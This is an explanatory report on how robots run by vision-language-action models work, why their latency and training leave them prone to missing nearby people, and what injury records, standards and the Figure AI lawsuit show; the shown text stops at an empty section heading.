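# Robots run by vision-language-action models near people in homes and warehouses

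## What are these robots, and what normally protects people from a robot?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. If someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the network generates the arm movements without a programmer having scripted them. Google's RT-2 gave this class of model its name in 2023. Since then, robots run by VLAs have folded laundry, made espresso and served at shop tills. These robots range from one arm bolted to a table to two arms on a wheeled base.

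Robots run by vision-language-action models (VLAs) remain a small minority. Most robots at work are single-purpose industrial machines that paint cars or assemble circuit boards. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) estimate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that there are around 5 million of these machines. The usual methods of protecting people from robots were developed around them, and many of these methods assume that somebody knows beforehand what the robot will do, but nobody fully knows this about a robot run by a VLA.

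### From camera image to motor command

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to describe a picture or answer questions about it. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work, which pair what the robot's sensors registered with the movements that followed. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Physical Intelligence, an American company, has published one of the more complete designs in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which gives enough detail to follow a command through the whole system.

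The robot supplies the model with up to four camera views: one from the front, one from each wrist and, on mobile robots, one from the rear. The software shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels and can add up to six earlier frames per camera, spaced a second apart. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt. The prompt contains the overall task ("clean the kitchen"), the next step ("open the fridge door") and a few labels for how to do the task, such as a speed and a quality score from 1 to 5. At run time, the developers always request quality 5 and a speed faster than about 85% of the recorded examples of the task.

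A vision-language backbone of about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) processes all this. A smaller attached network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, turns the backbone's internal activity into movement. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a list of 50 successive targets for the robot's joints or hands. Some other VLAs, including OpenVLA, generate movements one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates text (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *VLALagBench*).

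The list of targets is called an action chunk. The policy issues this short sequence of movements all at once, and the robot follows it until the policy's next output takes effect. A robot running π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 steps in a chunk and drops the rest when a newer chunk arrives.

The network sends joint targets to an ordinary motor controller. This proportional-derivative (PD) controller pulls each joint towards its current target, harder the further away the joint is, and damps the motion so that the arm does not overshoot. π0.7's predecessor, which Physical Intelligence tried out in three real homes, sent its targets directly to PD controllers, with no trajectory planning or collision detection, according to *π0.5* (2025). If someone's hand blocks the arm, the gap between the blocked joint and its target grows as later targets arrive, and the controller pushes harder, up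 to whatever limit the motors or their drives impose.

The home robots in *π0.5* had four cameras. The stage that chose the next subtask received all four views, but the stage that moved the arms and wheels received only the forward and wrist views. Even with a very good network, a person standing directly behind such a robot would ordinarily be missing from the images used to move it.

The training doesn't supply a rule about people either. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the images and the prompt, and no term in that objective represents people or the distance to them. If the human demonstrators tended to pause when a colleague walked past, the policy may well have learned to do the same, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise note that VLAs in general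 offer no guarantee against collisions with things that have no part in the task, and that people may enter the workspace during the task.

### How old the picture is

Most VLAs produce new output 3 to 10 times a second, but industrial robot controllers need input at least 500 times a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Action chunks close much of this gap. Most of the robots in the π0.7 experiments received 50 targets a second, so a full chunk covers one second of motion and the part the robot carries out covers 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The UR5e, a common commercial arm, received 20 targets a second, so the part it carries out lasts 0.75 or 1.25 seconds.

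Computing a chunk also takes time. The network in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end gaming graphics card, while the robot keeps following the previous chunk. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. The network often runs outside the robot. *FASTER* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a server that runs the model and a client on the robot that drives the motors.

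Wen and colleagues give a formula for what this adds up to. Suppose the robot carries out H steps of each chunk and the computation lasts L steps. The average age of the image behind each movement is then

(H − 1)/2 + L steps.

If a robot executes 25 steps per chunk at 50 steps a second, with a delay of 80 milliseconds, then the delay in steps, L, is 4. The average movement is based on a picture 16 steps, or 320 milliseconds, old. The last movement of the chunk is based on one 560 milliseconds old, and a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers more than 80 centimetres in that time. Developers can cut the average lag to 110 milliseconds in this example by running the network without a break and switching to each new chunk as soon as it is ready, but this takes far more computation. Longer stretches of uninterrupted execution also make the motion smoother, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*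 (2026) points out, so developers are constantly tempted to accept a robot that reacts late.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of delay in simulation, using robot arms that had to drop things into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, or take hold of a bowl or a drawer on a moving cabinet. When the target moved at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. The tasks test whether a robot can meet a moving object, which is a different skill from avoiding one. Still, a walking person moves more than ten times as fast as these targets.

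It is easier to protect people from a programmed arm, because its path, speed and load are written down before anyone switches it on. An engineer can run the cycle, measure the space the arm sweeps through, time how long it takes to stop from full speed, and use those measurements to place a fence at a safe distance. Even when software plans a new path each time, classical planners calculate it from explicit geometry, and Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) observe in *CoFreeVLA* that such planners typically sit in modules separate from the learned policy. A VLA generates its path a fraction of a second before the robot follows it. The action expert starts from random numbers, so the same scene can produce a different movement on the next attempt, and a new instruction produces a movement that nobody has tested. The ability to produce new movements is also what makes the technology attractive. Ai and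 colleagues report robots that loaded an air fryer under step-by-step spoken coaching and folded shirts with arms that had no laundry in their training data.

Changing the controller doesn't change the arm's maximum reach, the motors' maximum speed, or the robot's known weight. Engineers can still base protections on these, whatever the network outputs.

### Which robots are at work in late 2026

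There is little reason to think that most robots now in warehouses run VLAs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled arm that empties lorries and containers, has unloaded 50 million boxes and handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Stretch went on sale before the term "VLA" existed. Amazon's Proteus, a floor-level transport robot from 2022 that The Robot Report describes as able to operate safely around employees, also predates the term. Neither robot needed a VLA to do its job, though their makers may have changed the software since.

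A robot's ability to understand speech is also poor evidence that a vision-language-action model runs it. In June 2026 Amazon presented an upgraded mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). But a language model can respond to a prompt by choosing a programmed routine from a menu, without producing any motor commands. Amazon also has a 62-billion-parameter robot model running on 500 machines, according to HumanoidMegaHub, a news site that tracks the humanoid industry, but the parameter count doesn't establish what kind of model it is.

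Humanoids need the same caution, because a robot's human shape doesn't show what kind of controller it has. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic totes, has moved more than 100,000 of them at a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO. Two more GXO sites are due to start using Digit from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). In *Built for the Real World*, Agility describes the robot's safety design without mentioning a VLA. It says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, although it intends its fifth-generation model to work without them. GXO has a larger plan with another manufacturer, Apptronik, to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid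 robots* (2026).

The clear commercial examples of VLAs come from outside warehouses. Telexistence, a Japanese company, runs VLAs on robots that handle several tasks at convenience-store tills, according to the cloud-computing company AWS. Operators first guide the robots through the tasks by remote control, and the recordings become the training data.

The robots in everyday use in homes are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Rachman and colleagues describe household humanoids as prototypes, though 1X has taken orders for one, NEO, since October 2025. The trials in *π0.5* give a fair idea of what VLAs could do in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms in 2025. The robots put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer, in jobs that took about two to five minutes.

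Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, though more slowly than some forecasts. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. HumanoidMegaHub reported that Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted a little over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. To meet the projection, more would have to ship in the last quarter than in the first three combined. Counterpoint also found that theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third quarter's growth. This matters for safety because the people in such places have had no training and never agreed to work beside a robot.

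### The vocabulary of machine safety

Safety engineers call anything that could cause harm a hazard, such as a swinging arm, the gap between a gripper and a table, or a heavy box that might drop. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. In a risk assessment, engineers list the hazards over the machine's whole life, including cleaning, repair and foreseeable misuse, estimate the risk from each, and decide which risks they must reduce. ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, prescribes an order for reducing them. Designers first remove the hazard if they can, for instance with a lighter arm, then guard against what is left, and rely on warnings and instructions last.

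Protection often depends on the robot's control system working properly. A function of that system is called a safety function if its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Examples include a monitored speed limit and the circuit that stops an arm when someone opens the gate in its fence. The software that normally sets the arm's speed need not be a safety function if a separate monitor catches any excess speed.

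Each safety function has to reach a performance level (PL), a reliability grade from a to e. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, the required level depends on judgements about how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Level a is enough for a machine that might bruise an occasional visitor who can easily step aside, while level e is required for one that might kill a person who stands next to it all day and cannot get out of the way. Each level corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to act when someone needs it. Level d, for instance, allows less than one per million hours.

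People don't usually talk about AI performance in figures like these. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would hurt nobody, and a wrong movement is not the same as a failed safety function. But the comparison shows why nobody would want the policy to be the only protection a person has from a moving arm.

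When a safety function detects trouble, it usually triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot automatically. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. Either kind of stop can cut the power at once or, in what engineers call a category 1 stop, brake the robot under control and then cut the power.

### Why safety functions run on separate hardware

A robot's main controller plans, processes images, communicates with the warehouse network and receives updates, and any of these can go wrong in ways that no test has covered. A traditional safety controller only reads a switch, compares a speed with a limit, and removes power. It is simple enough that engineers can examine each part, work out how it could fail, and design it so that the failure stops the robot. For example, the wire to an emergency stop button carries a current for as long as the robot may move, so a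 broken wire has the same effect as a pressed button. Designers also duplicate the circuit, and the machine stops if the two copies give different results. For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of the standard ISO 10218 generally required performance level d and a structure in which no single fault could disable the safety function.

Up to its third generation, Agility Robotics' Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with the robot failed, the robot fell over, which is itself a hazard. Agility therefore moved the safety controller on board, as a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene when the main control system has a bug or issues a bad command. It also added a category 1 stop and a handheld control for the customer's staff. Agility judged that these measures still weren't enough to guarantee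 the safety of people nearby, so it kept the barriers.

The same separation can work for a VLA. A simple monitor can enforce a speed limit on a robot with a 5-billion-parameter policy as well as on one that repeats a fixed program, because it only needs to measure the speed of the joints. Detecting people is harder. A gate switch only detects that the gate has opened, and a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) only detects that something has broken a beam. These devices protect people reliably without recognising them because the site is laid out so that the robot should stop for anything that opens the gate or breaks a beam.

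### Keeping away or touching gently

When there is no fence, engineers have two basic ways to protect people. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) measures the robot's distance from people and slows or stops it to keep it from touching anyone while it is moving. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body.

Separation monitoring doesn't always require recognising what is nearby. A laser scanner beside a fixed arm can stop the arm for a person, a trolley or a stray carton alike. But a robot that unloads lorries or clears tables has to approach objects to pick them up, so it can't stop for everything nearby. Protection then depends on a perception system that can tell people from the objects the robot may approach. This system can fail in two ways. With a missed person, it doesn't detect the person at all, and the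 robot carries on at full speed. With an unclassified object, it detects something but can't tell whether it is a person, so someone must have decided in advance what the robot does in that case.

Force limits that apply at all times protect a person the cameras missed as well as one in plain view. But they keep the robot slow and restrict it to light loads, so operators will naturally want it to speed up when nobody is nearby. Once they allow that, the limits apply only when the robot detects a person, so force limiting, too, depends on detection. Limiting how hard an arm pushes also doesn't protect people from a knife in the gripper, a pan of hot water or the robot itself falling.

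Agility plans for its next Digit robot to work without barriers. The robot will detect people with an onboard NVIDIA computer as a safety function, and the company treats measuring AI failures as part of the safety case. Separate hardware can still ensure that the robot stops once the detector detects a person. But the detector relies on a learned model, and the traditional methods for proving a relay or a switch reliable do not show whether the model will detect someone.

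## What does the record show about robots injuring people?

Most official records of robot injuries concern programmed industrial machines, many of which couldn't detect people, so the records can't show how often a learned detector misses someone. They do give a reasonably accurate picture of what people were doing when a robot hurt them and what injuries they suffered.

### Deaths at work

The first known robot-related death in the United States happened at a car factory in 1979. An arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for another half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest count of later deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal work accidents for terms such as "robot", "driverless"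 and "laser guided", then read the description of each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Stationary robots were involved in 34 and mobile robots in seven. Robots that tend die-casting and injection-moulding machines were the most common type, with six deaths, followed by automated forklifts and welding robots with four each. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it touched the victim. Running machinery caught or crushed 25 of the victims, and only five deaths were classified as blows. This matters for the design of protective stops because a robot that halts after pinning someone may keep holding them.

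At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs bring people within reach of a machine that looks idle but may be waiting for a signal. In Michigan, a worker had climbed onto a robot to look for some tools when the injection-moulding machine started its next cycle. In Washington state, a worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed them. The usual precaution is to cut the power and lock the switch before going near the machine. This works even if the robot can't detect people, but it doesn't protect someone who doesn't realise they are within reach.

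Nobody has published how many of the victims were inside a guarded area for maintenance. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, a cage or a light curtain, but some of those ten people may have been outside the guard, and other descriptions may have left a guard out. Layne doesn't say how many of the ten were doing maintenance, so the overlap could be anything from none to ten. He treats these figures as lower bounds. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the later descriptions are also more detailed, so maintenance didn't necessarily become more dangerous.

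Even the total number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more than the later count, in a shorter period, so the two counts must have used different definitions or search methods. Keyword searches can also include deaths that robots didn't cause. *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot", from the public database of the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), includes a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes in April 2023.

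Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each span of five or six years over Layne's period, while annual worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may well have fallen. But this compares American deaths with worldwide installations, and neither figure accounts for how long anyone spent near a robot.

### Fingers, heads and feet

Employers covered by OSHA must report any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

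Sanders and colleagues conclude from this that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. Extremities are harder to detect than a person standing in full view. Someone whose hand is in a gripper may be almost entirely outside the camera's picture, and a sensor that looks for obstacles at shin height may not register a foot.

Robot accidents account for about ten severe injury reports a year. Employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds in 2024, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). But the federal system covers only about half of American workers, and it leaves out injuries that don't require hospital admission, unless the worker lost an eye or had an amputation.

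Compensation claims add some of the minor injuries missing from other records. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. In about 85% of these, the worker missed no more than a week of work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses, but the claims also include 38 crushing injuries, 34 injuries inside the skull and one death.

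Some robot-related injuries happen without a robot hitting anyone. Of the 1,076 robot-related claims in Ohio, 222 were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts for a robot, and 114 were for falls, slips and trips. In 165 claims, the worker struck against an object or a piece of equipment. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power. The total is therefore too high an estimate of how often moving robots hit people, although the true number of robot injuries is certainly higher than the number of claims.

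The Ohio claims are also inconclusive about guarding. The reviewers judged that 150 claims involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, but they couldn't tell for the other 590, or 55% of the total.

They also classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, but that figure is not strong evidence against letting people and robots share a space. The label is broad, covering jobs such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, before manufacturers sold many arms designed to work beside people. Such arms are unlikely to have caused three-quarters of these injuries.

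Claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, and their data end in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks. A count of injuries also leaves out those that robots prevent by taking over heavy or dangerous work. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that linked exposure to robots with a 5% fall in disability.

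Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities. Another 58 came from wholesale and retail, which may include some warehouse work. But most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so the data would not include claims from most of the biggest warehouses.

### Do robots make Amazon's warehouses more dangerous?

Amazon runs warehouses with and without robots, so their injury rates can be compared. In most of the robotic warehouses, low robots carry shelves across a fenced floor to people who stand at fixed stations. The fence keeps most workers away from the moving robots, so collisions are unlikely to explain much of any difference.

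In 2020 the American news organisation Reveal published internal Amazon records from 150 warehouses, covering 2016 to 2019. The rate of serious injuries, meaning those that led to days off or restricted duties, was more than 50% higher at robotic sites than at conventional ones. Reveal blamed the pace of work. Robots bring the shelves to the workers, who no longer spend their shift walking, so Amazon could expect them to pick as many as 400 items an hour instead of about 100. The workers repeat the same reaching and bending movements far more often, with fewer breaks.

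Amazon disputed this, arguing that its injury rates looked high because it recorded injuries diligently, and that robots spare workers long walks and heavy lifting. It later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries per hour worked than its other sites.

Academic research partly supports both sides. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by the economists Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found about 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but about 77% more of the less severe ones. A possible explanation is that robots took over some of the more dangerous work and left people with faster, more repetitive tasks.

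The main disagreement is over whether the strain comes from the robots or from the targets managers set for workers. Robotic and conventional sites differ in size, age and the kinds of goods they handle, so the effect of the robots is hard to isolate. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's researchers had linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon called the report misleading and said the company had found the internal analysis to be flawed. If speed is the main cause, Amazon could keep the robots and reduce injuries by lowering its targets.

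This evidence is little help in judging whether a robot would hit a person it failed to detect. The Amazon figures measure injuries among people who work at a robot's pace on the other side of a fence, and that risk would remain even if the robots detected everyone.

### The man and the box of peppers

In November 2023, a robot arm killed a technician in his forties at a produce distribution centre in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The arm moved boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man, who worked for a robotics company, was checking the robot's sensor when the arm seized him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

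The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from a box, and news outlets around the world repeated this. But one police officer told the Associated Press that the machine simply picked up boxes and had no advanced AI. Another rejected the idea that it had confused a human with a box, and said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot.

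Both accounts date from the first days after the death, so neither should count as a final finding. If the police were right, the sensor worked as intended and detected a box. The robot had no way of representing people, so it did not misjudge whether the object in front of it was a person. In this report's terms, the man was a missed person rather than an unclassified object.

A better image classifier might have saved him, but so might an interlock that cut the power when he came within the robot's reach. The circumstances were ordinary, since he was working on a sensor, as some of the victims in Layne's count were. His death also followed many less publicised accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which an operator was injured during a robot-related task, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

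### Humanoids and the suit against Figure AI

The American datasets include no injuries from humanoids, but they end too early to show whether humanoids are safe. Layne's count stops in 2017, the Ohio claims stop in 2020 and the severe injury reports that Sanders and colleagues analysed stop in 2022. Manufacturers have shipped most of their humanoids since the start of 2025.

Where records are lacking, people have turned to videos. In one from February 2025, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurches towards spectators at a festival in China before its handlers pull it back. In another, from May 2025, a Unitree robot hanging from a small crane thrashes about and knocks over equipment while two men stand close by. News reports of these episodes did not identify anyone as injured. A video can show that a robot moved violently, but it rarely shows whether a learned policy, a fixed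 routine or a remote operator was in control. Confirming an injury would require at least an identifiable victim, plus a medical record, an official report or an admission by the operator.

The most serious public allegations about a humanoid come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoids and runs them on its own VLA, Helix. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure dismissed him on 2 September because he had warned its executives about the robots.

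Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot and measured impacts twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports his estimate that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Another time, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025). Both incidents are alleged near misses, and neither account describes a Figure robot injuring anyone.

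The force figures are alarming but hard to interpret. The press accounts give only multiples of a threshold. They omit the force in newtons, the part of the body, the contact area and the duration, all of which matter when engineers set contact limits. A test can also measure what the hardware can do rather than what it does in normal use, though that capability still matters a great deal if nobody can guarantee what the robot's policy will do next. Gruendel also alleges that the robots lacked reliable presence sensing, so they might not have reduced their force when a person was near.

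His other complaints are about how the company managed safety. He says Figure dropped a plan to certify the emergency stop and removed a safety feature because the chief engineer disliked how it looked. He also says staff stood close to the robots without the necessary barriers or training. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds the allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Gruendel set up an anonymous survey to collect such reports, but according to Landymore, some employees took their concerns directly to him instead.

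Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that the company attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks before. No ruling or settlement seems to have been publicly reported since.

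Even a judgment might not settle how dangerous the robots are, because the suit is about retaliation and wrongful dismissal. According to DDG, one of the California laws involved protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another presumes retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can break a skull, or lose even if it can. The impact tests would be far more informative than the judgment, if the case makes them public.

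### What nobody counts

If a VLA-run robot injures a worker who then spends a night in hospital, the employer may have to report the injury to OSHA, but the report may not mention a robot. OSHA's public list of accidents gives the date, the industry, a short description and whether anyone died, but not the type of controller. A researcher comparing VLAs with programmed robots would have to guess it from the description. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reported in 2019 that there were no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury databases lacked detail on how injuries happened. Layne later wrote that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These would make robot injuries easier to find but wouldn't show what software was running.

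OSHA's rules don't require companies to report near misses, such as a robot missing a worker's wrist by an inch. Near misses are probably the best early evidence of poor detection, because they should be far more common than injuries. If a robot passes close to someone at full speed without slowing down, its detector may have failed, and the same failure could injure the next person. But in most cases only the company will know, and only if its staff or the robot's logs record the event.

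Nobody publishes how many hours VLA-run robots spend near people, so an absence of reported injuries is almost impossible to interpret. A fleet of 500 robots could go a year without hurting anyone because its detectors work well or because the robots work behind barriers, as Agility's Digit robots do. Injuries in private homes are even less visible, since the data on deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims cover only people at work.

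Regulators have dealt with part of this problem on the roads. In June 2021, three years after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order also covers cars with driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed together. Companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before the crash. In each report, they identify the vehicle and state whether it was driving itself or assisting a driver. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

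The order doesn't cover near misses. It also doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from its data alone. California has partly made up for this by requiring companies that test self-driving cars there to report their mileage. The order also tends to make companies with better data look worse, because a company whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of collisions that another manufacturer might never hear about.

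An equivalent order for robots could require a report whenever a learned policy was in control shortly before an injury. The report would include the software version and the hours the fleet had spent within reach of people. Such an order would be harder to enforce than the rule for cars, because a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report, while a robot that knocks over a customer may leave only a bruise. The most useful detail would be whether the robot had detected the person before touching them. The victim couldn't know that, so it would have to come from the robot's logs, which the company controls.

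## How can a learned policy fail to notice a person?

Even with complete logs, it may be unclear why a robot run by a vision-language-action model failed to react to someone. The person may never have appeared in its camera images, or may have appeared clearly without affecting the movements the model generated. Better-placed cameras would fix only the first problem.

### Blocked views

Robot cameras usually point at the work. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a two-armed robot with a central camera that covers 100 degrees and a 125-degree camera on each wrist. If such a robot held a carton 40 centimetres wide at a distance of 40 centimetres from the central camera, the carton would block about 53 of the 100 degrees. Three metres from the camera, the hidden strip would be 3 metres wide, enough for several people to stand in. The wrist cameras would be of little use because the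 carton would fill most of their view too. When an arm reaches into a shelf, the shelf also blocks the wrist camera, and the arm can block part of the central camera's view.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for VLAs, lists blocked views, lighting changes and viewpoint shifts among the causes of perception failure. A viewpoint shift can make a policy miss a person in full view, because the policy learned from pictures taken at another angle.

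### Demonstrations without bystanders

A policy that has never had to react to a person gains little from seeing one clearly. Song and colleagues point out that the large collections of robot demonstrations, including DROID, Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World, treat the robot as the only agent in the scene. If nobody reaches across the table in the recordings, the policy can't learn from them to pause for a reaching hand.

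Researchers recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shared the robot's workspace. They trained two VLAs on some of these recordings and, for comparison, trained the same VLAs on recordings of the same tasks without the person. When a person and a robot worked side by side at a table, robots running the policies trained with people present hit the person much less often than robots running the other policies.

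But including people in the recordings wasn't enough to teach the policy to avoid them. In an early version of one task, the operators stopped the robot's arms when the person came close, and the resulting policy frequently hit the person. When the operators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to move out of the way. The recordings show only ten people in one room, so it is unclear how well this behaviour would carry over to other people in other rooms.

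Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, also trained policies on demonstrations with people in them, and the policies still hit people often. The training covered 37 simulated tabletop tasks with an animated person nearby, with 300 demonstrations of each task. The four learned policies hit the person in 10% to 21% of episodes. The VLA π0, an ancestor of π0.7, had the highest success rate, at 19%, but hit the person in 21% of episodes. A simpler policy called ACT succeeded in only 10% and hit the person in 10%. A developer who chose between these two by success rate would pick the one that hit people about twice as often. The collision rates may be too high, because the animated people follow a script and don't dodge as a real person might.

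### Nothing to inspect

A conventional person detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Engineers can compare the boxes with the video and count the people it missed. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs targets for the robot's joints. Its internal activity may well contain information about people, but no part of its output is labelled "person". After a collision, engineers can't tell from the joint targets alone whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and still moved the robot into them.

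Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that explicit information about people helps a robot avoid hitting them. They wrote two conventional controllers that received the exact position of every object. One also received the person's pose and the stage of their current action, and it never hit anyone. The other, without this information, hit the person in 30% of episodes, more often than any of the learned policies. The first controller also had information about how the person's action changed the task, so the pose alone may not explain the whole difference. A real robot would have to estimate all of this from its sensors.

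### Movements already under way

A robot may also miss a person who arrives just after it has taken the image on which its next movements depend. The lag before it responds can exceed the half-second in the earlier example. One of the VLAs that Song and colleagues trained generates chunks of ten steps and learned from recordings made at ten steps a second. If a robot carried out a whole chunk at that rate before using a new image, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second could cover 1.5 metres in the meantime. The robot would not respond to that person until the next chunk took effect, however good its network was.

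### When the task outweighs the person

*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes trials in which people moved freely in view of a VLA controlling a UR5 arm or a soft robot. They had "zero influence" on the robot as long as they didn't cover or interrupt the workspace. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness and reliable performance around people. The result is good for finishing the task, but it also suggests that the robot would not slow down or change course for someone walking up to it.

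This is to be expected from imitation. If the people in the background had no effect on the recorded actions, learning to copy those actions doesn't teach the policy to respond to them. Ignoring them becomes a problem when one of them reaches for something on the table.

In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three learned policies in simulated tasks involving a person. The policies succeeded in 43% to 53% of the tasks in which the person showed them what to do, but each succeeded in only 10% of those in which the person intruded. They still carried out the steps in the right order, but they often failed to give way, keep a safe distance or recover afterwards. A run could fail without the robot hitting anyone, so the 90% failure rate is not a collision rate. Still, safety scores were at least 0.98 out of 1 in the other tasks, while the best policy scored 0.74 when the person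 intruded.

### Missed or unclassified?

A VLA does not output detections of people, so a robot that has to tell people from objects needs a separate detector. Most such detectors generate many candidate boxes, and the software discards those with confidence below a threshold. The threshold partly determines whether the robot treats a person detected with low confidence as an unclassified object or misses them.

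In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of them when the software kept every candidate detection, but 44% when it discarded those with a confidence below 0.5. So for more than a third of the pedestrians, ALFNet had put a box in roughly the right place and the threshold had removed it. A robot that kept these candidates as unclassified objects could at least respond to them, though it would also respond to many things that aren't people. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% with every candidate kept and 8.1% at the 0.5 threshold. Lowering the threshold can't help with that 1.2%, because the detector produced no adequate box for those pedestrians.

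### Whom detectors miss

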